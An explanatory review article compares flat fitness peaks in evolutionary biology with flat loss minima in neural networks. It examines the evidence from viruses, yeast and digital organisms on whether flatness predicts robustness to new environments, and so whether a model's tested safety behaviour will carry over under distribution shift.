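# Flat Fitness Peaks and Flat Loss Minima as Evidence of Robustness under Distribution Shift

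## What flatness means in evolution and in machine learning

Flatness measures how far a system's internal make-up can change before the system works worse. In population genetics, a fitness peak is flat when mutations rarely reduce an organism's fitness. In machine learning, a minimum is flat when small changes to a neural network's parameters barely raise its error. Researchers in both fields have asked whether flatness also brings broader robustness. For artificial intelligence, the practical question is whether a flat minimum gives an assessor reason to expect that a model's behaviour, especially its safety behaviour, will hold on inputs unlike those in the tests.

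A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside assessor runs on a model, usually before release, to learn whether it will do harmful things. A simple one sends the model several hundred harmful requests and measures the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. The developer's decision about release depends on how the model will behave with its users, who write in other languages, hold longer conversations and sometimes work hard to get around a refusal. This kind of difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives later is called a distribution shift, and a test result that does not carry over to deployment gives false assurance. Flatness is attractive here because anyone who has the weights can measure it in advance, without any inputs from deployment.

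### Fitness peaks and mutational robustness

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and a mutation is a change in it. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed picturing the relation between genotypes and reproductive success as a landscape, now called a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype has a place on a map, with similar genotypes close together, and the height of the ground at each point is that genotype's fitness, or reproductive rate. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than every genotype one mutation away. On a plateau, neighbouring genotypes have the same fitness. Biologists call this neutrality, and *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) treats it as one of four basic aspects of a landscape's shape.

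Mutational robustness is the share of a genotype's mutations that leave its fitness unchanged or nearly unchanged. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, use the term more broadly, for the extent to which an organism's traits stay the same when its genotype changes. They describe several sources of robustness, including the protein Hsp90, which helps other proteins fold properly and can hide the effects of mutations. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* defines a graded measure as one minus the average absolute difference in fitness between a genotype and its mutants, with more common mutations weighted more heavily. The score is 1 if all mutations are neutral and 0 if the original genotype has fitness 1 and all its mutants die.

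Measured fitness peaks differ in shape. Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, compared four green fluorescent proteins, using brightness as a proxy for fitness. For three of them, they made tens of thousands of mutants in bacteria and sorted the cells by brightness. They took data on the fourth from earlier work. In the two proteins with sharp peaks, half of the variants had stopped working at 3.2 and 4.1 mutations, compared with 5.8 and 6.2 in the two with flatter peaks. Height did not predict flatness, since the brightest and dimmest proteins both had sharp peaks. Relatedness did not predict it either, since one sharp-peaked and one flat-peaked protein shared 82% of their amino acids.

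In the same data, whether a peak counts as flat depends on the test. avGFP, the protein whose variants failed at 4.1 mutations, counts as sharp if a variant only has to glow. If it has to glow about as brightly as the original, half of avGFP's variants still pass at 2.2 mutations, a higher number than for any of the other three proteins (perhaps partly because the older measurements were noisier, which widened the range accepted as "about as brightly"). The number of mutations also matters, and a survey of only the nearest neighbours could have missed much of the difference between sharp and flat peaks. On all four peaks, the combined effect of two mutations could usually be predicted from their separate effects. Beyond five mutations, interactions between mutations dominated on the sharp peaks but stayed rare on the flat ones.

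Environmental robustness is how well an organism keeps its fitness when its surroundings change but its genes do not. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* defines it separately from robustness to mutation. The distinction is necessary because the fitness landscape itself depends on the environment. Manivannan and Ogbunugafor (2026), in *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity*, analysed 12 data sets in which experimenters had measured the same genotypes under more than one condition, for example 16 genotypes of a malaria parasite at ten concentrations of the drug pyrimethamine. The landscapes changed appreciably between conditions, in ways particular to each system. The same genotype may therefore be on a plateau in one environment and on a slope in another.

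### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the network does on a given set of examples. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss further.

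Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, compares genes, as the coordinates of a fitness landscape, to weights, as the coordinates of a loss landscape. Selection pushes populations uphill and training moves weights downhill, so a flat fitness peak corresponds to a flat loss minimum.

For a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope steepens as the weight moves away from the minimum. Near the minimum, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance. With many weights, one number is not enough because the surface can be steep in one direction and level in another. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions,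 and the largest is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

The idea that flat minima are desirable dates from the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for weights that could be written down imprecisely. Their algorithm searched for the weights surrounded by the largest box of settings in which the error stayed below a tolerable level. A larger box means that the network can be described in fewer bits, and by the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description should overfit less, meaning that it picks up less of the noise in its training examples. In one test with 200 noisy training points, their networks came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest error rate that the noise allowed, while ordinary training ended 1.1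 to 1.4 points above it. Their 1997 article *Flat Minima* describes a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant, and later authors repeat this wording. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the concept slightly further back, to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument was about noise and small samples. They assumed that training and future examples came from the same underlying relation, and therefore that a minimum of the training error lay close to weights that suit the relation as a whole. The assumption of a shared relation fails under distribution shift.

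### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed by a stated amount, and flatness is low sharpness. Beyond that, there is "no commonly agreed upon definition" (*On the geometry of flat minima*, 2025). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives two widely used definitions.

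Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss when random noise is added to all the weights at once. The radius, ρ, is the typical size of the noise on each weight. The slope is zero at a minimum, so to a good approximation the rise depends only on curvature. Because the noise is independent across weights, the cross terms average out, and each weight contributes half its own curvature times ρ². These contributions add up to about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian.

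Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of length ρ or less can produce. Near a minimum, the loss rises most when the perturbation lies entirely along the direction of greatest curvature, so worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

These two measures can disagree about which network is flatter. For example, suppose two networks each have 1,000 weights and a simple bowl-shaped loss. Network A has curvature 1 in every direction, while network B has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the rest. At a radius ρ of 0.1, average-case sharpness is 5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks ten times flatter. Worst-case sharpness is 0.005 for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks a hundred times sharper. A's average exceeds its worst case because ρ is the size of the noise on each weight in the average-case definition, but the total length of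 the perturbation in the worst-case one. Noise of 0.1 on each of 1,000 weights has a total length of about 3.2. A sharpness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition and radius.

Real networks look more like B than like A. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived interest in the subject with their own worst-case measure, the highest loss inside a small box around the trained weights. Around the sharp minima they found, the loss rose steeply in only around 5% of the space and was fairly level in most other directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues add a refinement called adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. It answers the objection that a reparameterisation, a change of weights that leaves every output the same, can change the plain measures arbitrarily.

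### Perturbed weights, further training and new inputs

A model that has passed its tests may face three kinds of change. Its weights may shift slightly, for instance when an operator rounds them to fewer digits to save memory. Someone may train it further, as a company does when it adapts a general model to its own documents. Or the inputs may change while the weights stay the same.

Sharpness measures how much the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. This is only partly informative about further training, because the new examples determine the direction in which the weights move and can move them far. A worst-case measurement limits the increase in the original loss as long as the weights stay within the stated radius, but an average over random directions does not limit the increase in the particular direction that training takes. The same caution applies to the safety basin, the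 region of weights around a safety-trained model in which it still refuses harmful requests. New inputs do not change the weights, so a sharpness measurement does not directly test how the model handles them.

A deployed model nearly always receives new inputs and sometimes undergoes further training. Random disturbance of its weights is rarer still. The comparison with evolution is weakest here, because genes mutate continually in every population, while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between releases. In evolution, a flat peak directly helps mutated descendants keep functioning. Under heavy mutation, this benefit can outweigh a lower reproductive rate, an effect known as survival of the flattest. The biological counterpart of new inputs is a changed environment, where the property that matters is environmental robustness.

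There is also some direct evidence that the analogy holds only in part. Skriloff trained small networks alternately on two tasks to test whether the factors that govern adaptation to alternating environments in a biological model also governed the networks. One factor that matters in the biological model is the size of the neutral set, roughly the extent of the plateau on which a task is solved. Across 9,720 training runs, it accounted for at most 0.03% of the variation in how much the networks forgot or how well they mastered both tasks, while the amount of disagreement between the tasks accounted for 50% and 94%, respectively. Skriloff suggests that this is because a population spreads over a plateau and samples many points of it, whereas a single training run occupies one. These were tiny networks on artificial tasks, and the experiment concerns further training more than new inputs, but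 it is a reason not to assume that conclusions from biology apply to neural networks just because the two landscapes look similar.

### The displaced loss surface

Flatness may help a network handle new inputs because loss depends on the data as well as the weights. Changing the examples changes the height of every point on the loss surface. If this shifts the whole surface sideways, the weights stay the same but the bottom of the valley moves, leaving the network a little way up the slope. In a wide, flat valley, its loss barely rises. Keskar and colleagues illustrated the idea with a sketch of one flat and one sharp valley.

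The added loss is half the curvature times the square of the displacement. At a displacement of 0.1, the loss rises by ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 for a minimum with curvature 1, and by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 for a minimum with curvature 100. This calculation assumes that the surface moves only a little and keeps its shape, and both conditions matter. If the displacement is 1 instead of 0.1, the loss at the flat minimum also rises by 0.5, so a curvature 100 times lower allows only 10 times the displacement for the same added loss.

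Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, derived the version for many weights. The test loss at the training minimum is roughly the test loss at the nearest test minimum plus a curvature term. This term is half the curvature along the line between the two minima, multiplied by the squared distance between them. In their experiments with the image classifier VGG16, the formula predicted the test loss well, and the curvature term was the larger of the two terms.

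The formula also shows what a flatness measurement leaves out. The relevant curvature is that of the loss on the new data, which an assessor does not have before deployment. Only the curvature along the direction of the displacement matters, and nobody knows that direction in advance, which is why Bradley and colleagues recommend low curvature in every direction. The loss at the new minimum may also be higher, and flatness at the old minimum does not reduce it. Finally, displacement and curvature can be related. In VGG16, training with more random noise led to flatter minima that lay further from their test minima. The lower curvature more than offset the greater distance in that case, but the formula does not guarantee that it always will.

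He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, tested whether the surface slides without changing shape for ResNet-110, a network that classifies small photographs. They plotted training loss and test loss along one direction through the trained weights, aligned the heights of the two lowest points, and slid the test curve sideways. A slide of 0.4 cut the largest mismatch between the curves from 0.223 to 0.0335, a close fit. They report similar results for other directions, models and data sets. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the experiment supports the assumption for new inputs from the same distribution but does not test it under distribution shift.

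Recent statements of the argument have the same limitation. The derivation in *ZENITH* (2026) assumes that the test surface has the same curvature as the training surface because both sets of data come from one distribution. That justification no longer holds once the distribution changes. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) tries to fill this gap with a theorem that a shift in the inputs is equivalent to a perturbation of the weights plus a constant. This is plausible for one input to one artificial neuron, since a suitable change in the weights can alter the neuron's output by the same amount as a change in the input. It is much harder for a single change of weights to reproduce the shift's effect on thousands of inputs at once, and harder still for that change to be small, as the flatness argument requires.

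*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) works through a simple case with a large displacement, using a model with two weights and two settings. One input feature has the same relation to the right answer in both settings. The other is the better predictor within each setting, but its relation to the answer reverses between them. The best weight on the reversing feature is about +0.5 in one setting and −0.5 in the other, so the minimum moves by about 1, ten times the displacement in the worked example above. High curvature makes the resulting error worse, in line with the intuition, but at that distance even a curvature of 1 produces an error of about 0.5.

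The shape of the surface can change as well. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) plots the loss surface of an image classifier as its test images become noisier. Heavy noise made the surface flatter and the loss higher. The trained weights degraded less than weights picked at random from the same region. This gives the intuition some support, although the surface clearly changed shape rather than only shifting.

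The same paper contains a cleaner counterexample. In some sets of handwritten digits, certain pixels near the edge are dark in every training image. A dark pixel has the value zero, so the weight on it has no effect on the training loss, and the loss surface is perfectly flat along that weight. If fog or a brighter background lights up the pixel in deployment, a network with a weight of 0 on it is unaffected, but a network with a large weight there may change its answer. Ordinary training tends to leave such weights small, since they start near zero and many training methods penalise large ones, and this protects the network. The protection does not come from curvature, because two networks that differ only in these weights have the same score on every measure of sharpness on the training images.

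## Evolution experiments on flat peaks and changed environments

Biologists have asked why populations settle on flat peaks and whether organisms that tolerate mutations also tolerate heat, drugs or a new host. Mutation alone can explain the first, since frequent mutations favor flat peaks even if the environment never changes. The second is the biological version of an evaluator's question, whether a model at a flat loss minimum will be robust under distribution shift. The two questions are linked because the threats a population has had to survive affect which mutations it tolerates.

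### Why a slower genotype can win

Suppose that an organism leaves f offspring per generation and that each offspring carries U new mutations on average. If a share v of mutations is neutral, each offspring carries U(1 − v) harmful ones on average. When mutations strike independently of one another, the chance that an offspring escapes harmful mutations altogether is exp(−U(1 − v)). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any harmful mutation ends the line of descent. The genotype's descendants then multiply each generation by

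f × exp(−U(1 − v)).

In this comparison, the fit genotype has a replication rate of 2.0 and a neutral share of 0.1, while the flat one has a rate of 1.5 and a neutral share of 0.6.

| Mutations per genome per generation (U) | Growth factor, fit genotype | Growth factor, flat genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.44 |
| 0.58 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Above a U of about 0.58, the flat genotype outcompetes the fit one although it replicates more slowly. The two grow equally fast when U times the difference in their neutral shares (0.5) equals the logarithm of the ratio of their replication rates (0.288). At one mutation per genome, the fit population shrinks by about a fifth each generation, while the flat one barely maintains its size. Flatness adds very little to growth when mutations are rare. At a U of 0.001, raising the neutral share from 0.1 to 0.6 increases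 growth by only 0.05%.

*Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* (Blundell, Gallagher and Fink, 2012) uses a version of the formula for low mutation rates, f(1 − U(1 − v)). It also explains why a population moves towards the flattest part of a plateau of equally fit genotypes. Genotypes at the edge lose more of their offspring to mutations that leave the plateau, so over many generations the population concentrates in the interior. For example, a plateau might have four genotypes, each with three possible mutations. The central genotype's mutations lead to the other three genotypes, so all of them are neutral. Each outer genotype has one neutral mutation, back to the centre, and two that leave the plateau. If the population were spread evenly, half of its mutations would be neutral. In the long run, 37% of the population has the central genotype,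 and the neutral share rises to 58%.

Wilke and Adami (2003) describe this as a selective pressure towards regions dense in neutral genotypes, and point out that it can exceed the pressure to replicate faster. The pressure towards neutral regions operates only if many mutants are alive at once. Channon, Aston and colleagues (2011), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, give the usual condition that population size times mutations per genome per generation should be well above one. Ordinary training follows a single network, so this explanation of flat peaks applies to flat minima only if an evolutionary algorithm does the training.

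Channon and colleagues also simulated even higher mutation rates. Their organisms were strings of 30 letters, and the landscape had a high, narrow peak, where fitness fell to zero within two mutations, and a lower, broad peak, where it took five. Half of each population started on each peak, and they ran every combination of settings 2,000 times for 10,000 generations. With 100 individuals, 95% of runs had lost the narrow peak at a mutation rate of 1.08% per letter, and 95% had lost the broad one at 1.85%. With ten individuals, the corresponding rates were 0.15% and 0.40%. Flat peaks therefore have the advantage only within a range of mutation rates, above which populations lose both peaks, and this range is lower for small populations.

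### Competitions between fit and flat genotypes

Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and three colleagues tested the prediction in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete with one another. They bred 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors. The two populations in each pair lived under identical conditions, except that one had a mutation rate four times as high. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers had the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and in every pair the slower genotype gained the advantage as the rate rose. The team named this effect "survival of the flattest".

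The reversal in all twelve pairs strongly supports the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence of how often evolution gives up speed for flatness, because the team chose these pairs for their large difference in speed and excluded the other 28. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami (2004) tracked how the programs changed as they adapted to a high mutation rate. The average harm done by a mutation fell until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations were neutral, though the programs often lost some replication speed in exchange. Edlund and Adami interpret this to mean that the programs had separated their vital sections, so that an error in one no longer disrupted another.

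The resulting peaks are flat in many directions but drop steeply in others. Franklin and colleagues re-analysed the effect in 2019 and found that adaptation to a high mutation rate had increased the share of lethal mutations as well as the share of harmless ones. *Moderate Amounts of Epistasis are Not Evolutionarily Stable in Small Populations* (Sydykova, LaBar and colleagues, 2020) highlights this surprising result. One possible reason is that a lethal mutation removes only one offspring from the lineage, whereas a mildly harmful one stays in the lineage and others add to it. A worst-case measure of sharpness would rate such a peak as sharp, although it does well under heavy mutation.

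In 2006, Codoñer and colleagues studied the question in living plants using viroids, which are short strands of infectious RNA that code for no proteins. They set a slow-replicating but genetically varied viroid against a faster, less varied one. The slow viroid competed more successfully in plants exposed to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) considered this result compatible with survival of the flattest, but thought direct proof required showing that the outcome of a competition depends on the mutation rate and measuring the average effect of mutations in each competitor.

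They met both requirements with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus that infects livestock. Population A came from an artificial assembly of several isolates, and population B came from a natural isolate. Their genomes differed at 54 positions. After both had adapted to the same laboratory conditions for about 100 generations, population A contained the fastest-growing viruses but also a long tail of slow-growing ones. Fitness varied 30 times as much among A's clones as among B's.

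Without a mutagen, A outcompeted B. B improved steadily as the researchers added more 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes copying errors, and it outcompeted A above a dose of about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also shifted the competition in B's favour. B carried more mutations than A with and without the drug, so its advantage did not come from making fewer errors. Competitions between four pairs of single clones showed the same trend on average.

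Sanjuán and colleagues then investigated why B was robust. They took 24 lineages of each virus through repeated bottlenecks for about 25 generations, so that harmful mutations accumulated by chance, and estimated how often these mutations arose and how much they reduced fitness on average. The rates did not differ significantly (0.062 per genome per generation in A and 0.112 in B), but the average reduction in fitness was 0.443 in A and 0.061 in B on a logarithmic scale. B's peak was flat because its mutations were mild, and there is no sign that fewer of them were harmful. The growth formula above cannot capture this difference because it treats every harmful mutation as fatal. It would predict that B, which replicates more slowly and has at least as many harmful mutations, loses at every mutation rate.

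### Small populations and steep-sided peaks

In a small population, chance strongly affects which members leave offspring. This effect, called genetic drift, allows slightly harmful mutations to spread until every member carries them. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017) found that small populations evolve protection against drift, which can take the form of a steep-sided fitness peak.

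The reasoning starts from how a population climbs. Suppose that one peak is reachable by many small improvements and a slightly lower one by a single large improvement. On the peak made of small steps, each step back down is only slightly harmful, so drift keeps undoing the climb. On the steep peak, any step down is costly enough for selection to remove it even in a small population. LaBar and Adami derived the population size below which the lower, steeper peak is the more likely home:

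1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / 2ε.

Here n is the number of steps up the higher peak, ε is the difference in height, and κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With two steps and a κ of 0.01, the critical size is about 231 if the steep peak is 0.01 lower, and about 47 if it is 0.05 lower. Drift favours the steep peak only if the difference in height is small.

To test the idea on a more complicated landscape, they evolved 100 small populations (100 digital organisms each) and 100 large ones (10,000 each) for 100,000 generations. They took the most common genotype from each population, made all 1,250 of its possible single mutants and measured their fitness. They also started new populations of only 50 individuals from each genotype and ran them for 1,000 generations to see how much fitness they lost. The table gives medians.

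| | Genotypes from small populations | Genotypes from large populations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mutations | 40% | 26% |
| Slightly harmful mutations (cost under 5%) | 11% | 31% |
| More harmful but not lethal mutations | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal mutations | 33% | 37% |
| Mean fitness of single mutants, relative to the original | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| Fitness lost in the drift test | 1% | 6% |

LaBar and Adami compared genotypes of equal fitness from the two groups, because those from small populations were less fit to begin with and might just have been lower down the same peaks. The small populations still had fewer slightly harmful mutations at every fitness level examined. In another experiment, LaBar and Adami prevented harmful mutations while the small populations evolved. Those populations ended up with more slightly harmful mutations in their neighbourhood (19%) and lost 5% of their fitness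 in the drift test.

The row for mean mutant fitness matters most to anyone who wants to summarise flatness in one number. By that average, which is close to the graded measure of mutational robustness described earlier, the two groups are equally flat. But one group lost six times as much fitness as the other under drift, because the same average can come from many slightly harmful mutations or from a mixture of harmless and disastrous ones.

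Sydykova and colleagues modelled populations subject to both drift and frequent mutation. In their model, the fitness of a genotype with k harmful mutations is exp(−s × k^q), where s sets how much the first mutation reduces fitness and q controls whether further mutations strengthen or weaken each other's effects. With s at 0.01, ten mutations reduce fitness by about 10% if q is 1, by 63% if q is 2 and by 3% if q is 0.5. Average fitness in small populations was lowest at an intermediate q. When the simulation allowed q to mutate, populations that started below this value evolved gentler slopes, and those that started above it evolved steeper ones. Raising the mutation rate mainly hurt populations on steep slopes. A robust population can therefore have either shape, depending on where it started, but a steep peak that protects against drift leaves a population vulnerable if mutations become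 frequent.

### The congruence hypothesis

Mutation and drift do not change the environment, but organisms that tolerate mutations might also tolerate new environments. This idea goes back at least to the biologist Conrad Waddington in the 1940s. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, summarises Waddington's intuition that mutations, environmental changes and chance fluctuations inside a cell all act through the same molecular processes, so whatever buffers one should buffer the others.

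Ancel and Fontana gave the idea a precise form in 2000 with simulations of RNA folding. A strand of RNA folds by pairing with itself, and at ordinary temperatures heat shifts it among several shapes. A mutation can change which shape is the most stable. In the simulations, the shapes a molecule took on because of heat tended to be the shapes its mutants adopted, a match that Ancel and Fontana called plastogenetic congruence. Selection for molecules that kept one shape despite the heat therefore also produced molecules whose mutants kept it. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* (Butković, González and colleagues, 2020) states the resulting hypothesis for whole organisms, that mutational robustness arises as a by-product of strong selection for environmental robustness.

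The hypothesis is attractive because direct selection for mutational robustness is weak when mutations are rare, as the gain of 0.05% in the earlier example shows, whereas a hot day affects every member of a population at once. Meiklejohn and Hartl argued along these lines in 2002 for "a single mode of canalization", where canalization is the biologists' term for this kind of buffering. Szöllősi and Derényi added evidence from natural molecules in 2009. They studied the precursors of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. Earlier work had found no relation between these molecules' tolerance of mutations and the usual measures of environmental robustness. They instead measured environmental robustness from the full range of shapes a molecule takes at a given temperature, and found that it correlated strongly with tolerance of mutations. Whether the two kinds of robustness go together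 can thus depend on how researchers measure them.

The hypothesis is that environmental robustness leads to mutational robustness, but an evaluator who measures flatness to predict behaviour on new inputs has to reason the other way. That inference is reliable only if mutational robustness rarely has other causes, and the competitions described above show that a high mutation rate can also produce a flat peak, even in a constant environment. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* (2007) argues that mutational robustness was selected directly in yeast as well. It also cites fruit-fly experiments in which both kinds of robustness were correlated with a trait's importance to fitness. This suggests that the two may be linked because organisms protect their most important traits against both mutation and environmental change.

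### Tests in yeast and viruses

In the largest test, Lehner compared 4,656 yeast strains, each missing a different nonessential gene. He measured environmental robustness by counting the conditions in which a strain grew poorly, and mutational robustness by the share of second mutations that killed or weakened it. Strains that grew poorly in many conditions also tended to tolerate fewer further mutations, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would be complete agreement). The correlation was still 0.34 without the conditions that involved drugs, which can resemble a gene deletion because they block a protein.

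The correlation of 0.39 between environmental and mutational robustness is about as strong as such noisy data could reveal, since two independent screens for environmental robustness correlated at only 0.39, and two for mutational robustness at 0.41. But a generally weak strain might do poorly in any test, which would create a correlation without any shared buffering. Deleting a whole gene is also a much larger change than the single-letter mutations that make up most of a genotype's neighbourhood.

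Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, used measurements of 220 traits in about 200 cells from each of 4,718 deletion strains and identified more than 300 genes whose loss made the cells more variable. They called this a loss of robustness to environmental variation, a term that is easy to misread because all the cells had grown in the same rich medium. Lehner uses these data to measure robustness to chance differences between cells. By that measure, steadiness within one medium correlated with tolerance of different conditions at only about 0.2.

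Experiments on viruses can establish cause because the researchers control what the viruses are selected for. In 2010, Domingo-Calap, Pereira-Gómez and Sanjuán grew Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, under periodic pulses of heat until it became more heat-resistant, and then exposed it to a treatment that causes random mutations. Butković and colleagues report that the heat-resistant viruses withstood the mutations better than control viruses did. This is good evidence that selection for heat resistance can flatten a fitness peak, but it leaves open whether a virus on a flat peak will resist heat.

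Experiments on another bacterial virus, Φ6, come closer to answering that. *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (Montville, Froissart and colleagues, 2005) studied populations that had evolved with either frequent or infrequent co-infection, in which several viruses enter the same cell. A co-infecting virus can supply a working copy of a protein that another virus can no longer make, which weakens selection for robustness. The viruses that had mostly infected cells alone should therefore tolerate mutations better. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) exposed 12 robust and 12 brittle clones to 45 °C for five minutes. The two groups did not differ in survival.

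The groups diverged only after further evolution. McBride and colleagues repeated the heat shock for ten days, letting the survivors grow at 25 °C in between, for a total of 50 generations. By the end, survival had increased more in the lineages founded by robust clones. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (2024), a review, reports that tests found no measurable difference in mutation rate that could explain the faster adaptation. Mutational robustness thus gave these viruses no immediate protection against an unfamiliar stress, but it helped their descendants acquire some. The finding may be more relevant to a model that will be trained further than to a deployed model with fixed weights, which has no counterpart to those 50 generations.

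Butković and colleagues later tested turnip mosaic virus in thale cress, a common laboratory plant. They compared a strain that was new to this host with a descendant that had adapted to it over 12 passages, and scored infections from 0 to 12 by how many plants fell ill and how soon. The adapted strain scored 7.33 and the unadapted one 1.17. After treatment with a mutagen, the adapted strain's score fell significantly, by 82% to 1.33, while the unadapted strain's score did not change significantly. Across two constant and two fluctuating temperature regimes, the adapted strain's results varied 72% more than the unadapted strain's. Butković and colleagues conclude that adaptation had moved the virus to a high, narrow peak and made it fragile to both mutations and temperature changes.

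Their numbers support this less firmly than the significance tests suggest. The unadapted strain's score fell by 71%, from 1.17 to 0.33, which is close to the adapted strain's 82% drop. The experiment had little chance of detecting the unadapted strain's drop, because each group had 12 plants and the score started close to zero. The temperature comparison has a similar weakness, since a virus that barely infects its host in any conditions can't vary much between them. An organism with low fitness can look robust because its fitness can't fall much further, and a neural network whose loss is high everywhere can look robust for the same reason.

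### Mutations that are neutral in only some environments

About a fifth of yeast's genes are essential for growth, and deleting any one of another two fifths has no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions, according to *Power provides protection*. This suggests that yeast sits on a broad fitness plateau. In 2008, Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported 1,144 experiments testing how much of that plateau remained when the environment changed. They grew collections of yeast deletion strains under chemical or environmental stress and found that 97% of gene deletions had a measurable effect on growth in at least one condition.

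The standard for counting a deletion as harmful was lenient, since harm in one condition out of a very large number was enough, and some of the conditions were drugs that yeast would never meet outside a laboratory. Most deletions could still be harmless in most conditions, but the result shows that a mutation can't be called neutral without naming the environment. This is consistent with Lehner's correlation, which partly relies on the same data. Lehner found that a strain that tolerates more mutations than another tends to tolerate more conditions too. That ranks strains by robustness, but it doesn't guarantee that a given deletion will be harmless in every condition, because Hillenmeyer and colleagues found that even a robust organism needs nearly every gene in some condition. A ranking might help a developer choose between two models, but an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe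 to release needs something closer to a guarantee.

A deletion can be harmless for two reasons. The cell may have slack, such as a second gene that does the same job or a protein more stable than it needs to be, or it may not be using the gene at all. Yeast that gets an amino acid from its food can lose a gene for making that amino acid without any effect, until it moves to food that lacks it. Growth in the original medium is the same in both cases, so measuring growth there does not distinguish slack from disuse. Slack may well help in a new environment, but disuse offers no protection, and mutations that accumulate in an unused gene can harm the organism if it comes to need that gene.

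The edge pixels described earlier are a clear case of disuse in a neural network, because the network never uses the weights on them for the training images. The same problem arises for any behaviour that depends on an input absent from the tests.

Duplicate genes account for only part of yeast's tolerance of gene deletions, as *Power provides protection* also notes, so a plateau alone does not show that duplicates cause it. Experimenters have to change the growth medium to find out whether they do.

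### When the two kinds of robustness go together

The case for congruence is strongest when mutations and environmental stress do the same kind of damage. Heat and mutation can both loosen the bonds that hold an RNA molecule or a protein in shape, and a molecule with extra stability can tolerate more of either. Qβ's response to heat selection is consistent with this, although Butković and colleagues note that the link in viruses still lacks a mechanistic explanation.

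Heat resistance can also depend on one small part of an organism, in which case general tolerance of mutations contributes little. According to the Φ6 review, mutations that help the virus survive heat commonly affect two proteins on its outer surface. The best-known mutation fills a pocket in one of these proteins and probably makes it more stable. It slows the ordinary virus's growth at 25 °C, but in another genetic background it improves both growth and heat resistance. A virus could tolerate mutations well across the rest of its genome and still have a surface protein that breaks down at 45 °C.

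Robustness to a new environment also depends on the range of past environments. In a 2019 experiment that the Φ6 review describes, Zhao and Duffy grew the virus for 30 transfers on alternating species of bacteria. Its fitness always improved on the new host they had included. On another new host, which they had left out, its fitness stayed the same or fell, so the robustness it gained did not extend beyond the hosts it had evolved on. However, the review also reports that populations that had evolved with little co-infection, a condition expected to favour mutational robustness, did better than their counterparts on two bacterial hosts on which they had not evolved. These populations also produced more offspring per infected cell, which may explain their success without robustness.

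Whether mutational robustness helps a population also depends on how long the environment lasts. The growth formula describes a population that has had time to spread over its plateau. Blundell and colleagues calculated how many individuals a population loses before then, and found that the loss depends on a property of the plateau's shape that they call regularity, which is uncorrelated with robustness. In one of their examples, two plateaus allow the same long-term growth, but populations that start from a random genotype reach on average 25% of their potential size on one and 70% on the other. If the less regular plateau allowed growth 1% faster, its population would still need about 100 generations to catch up, so the more robust population can end up smaller if the environment changes more often than that.

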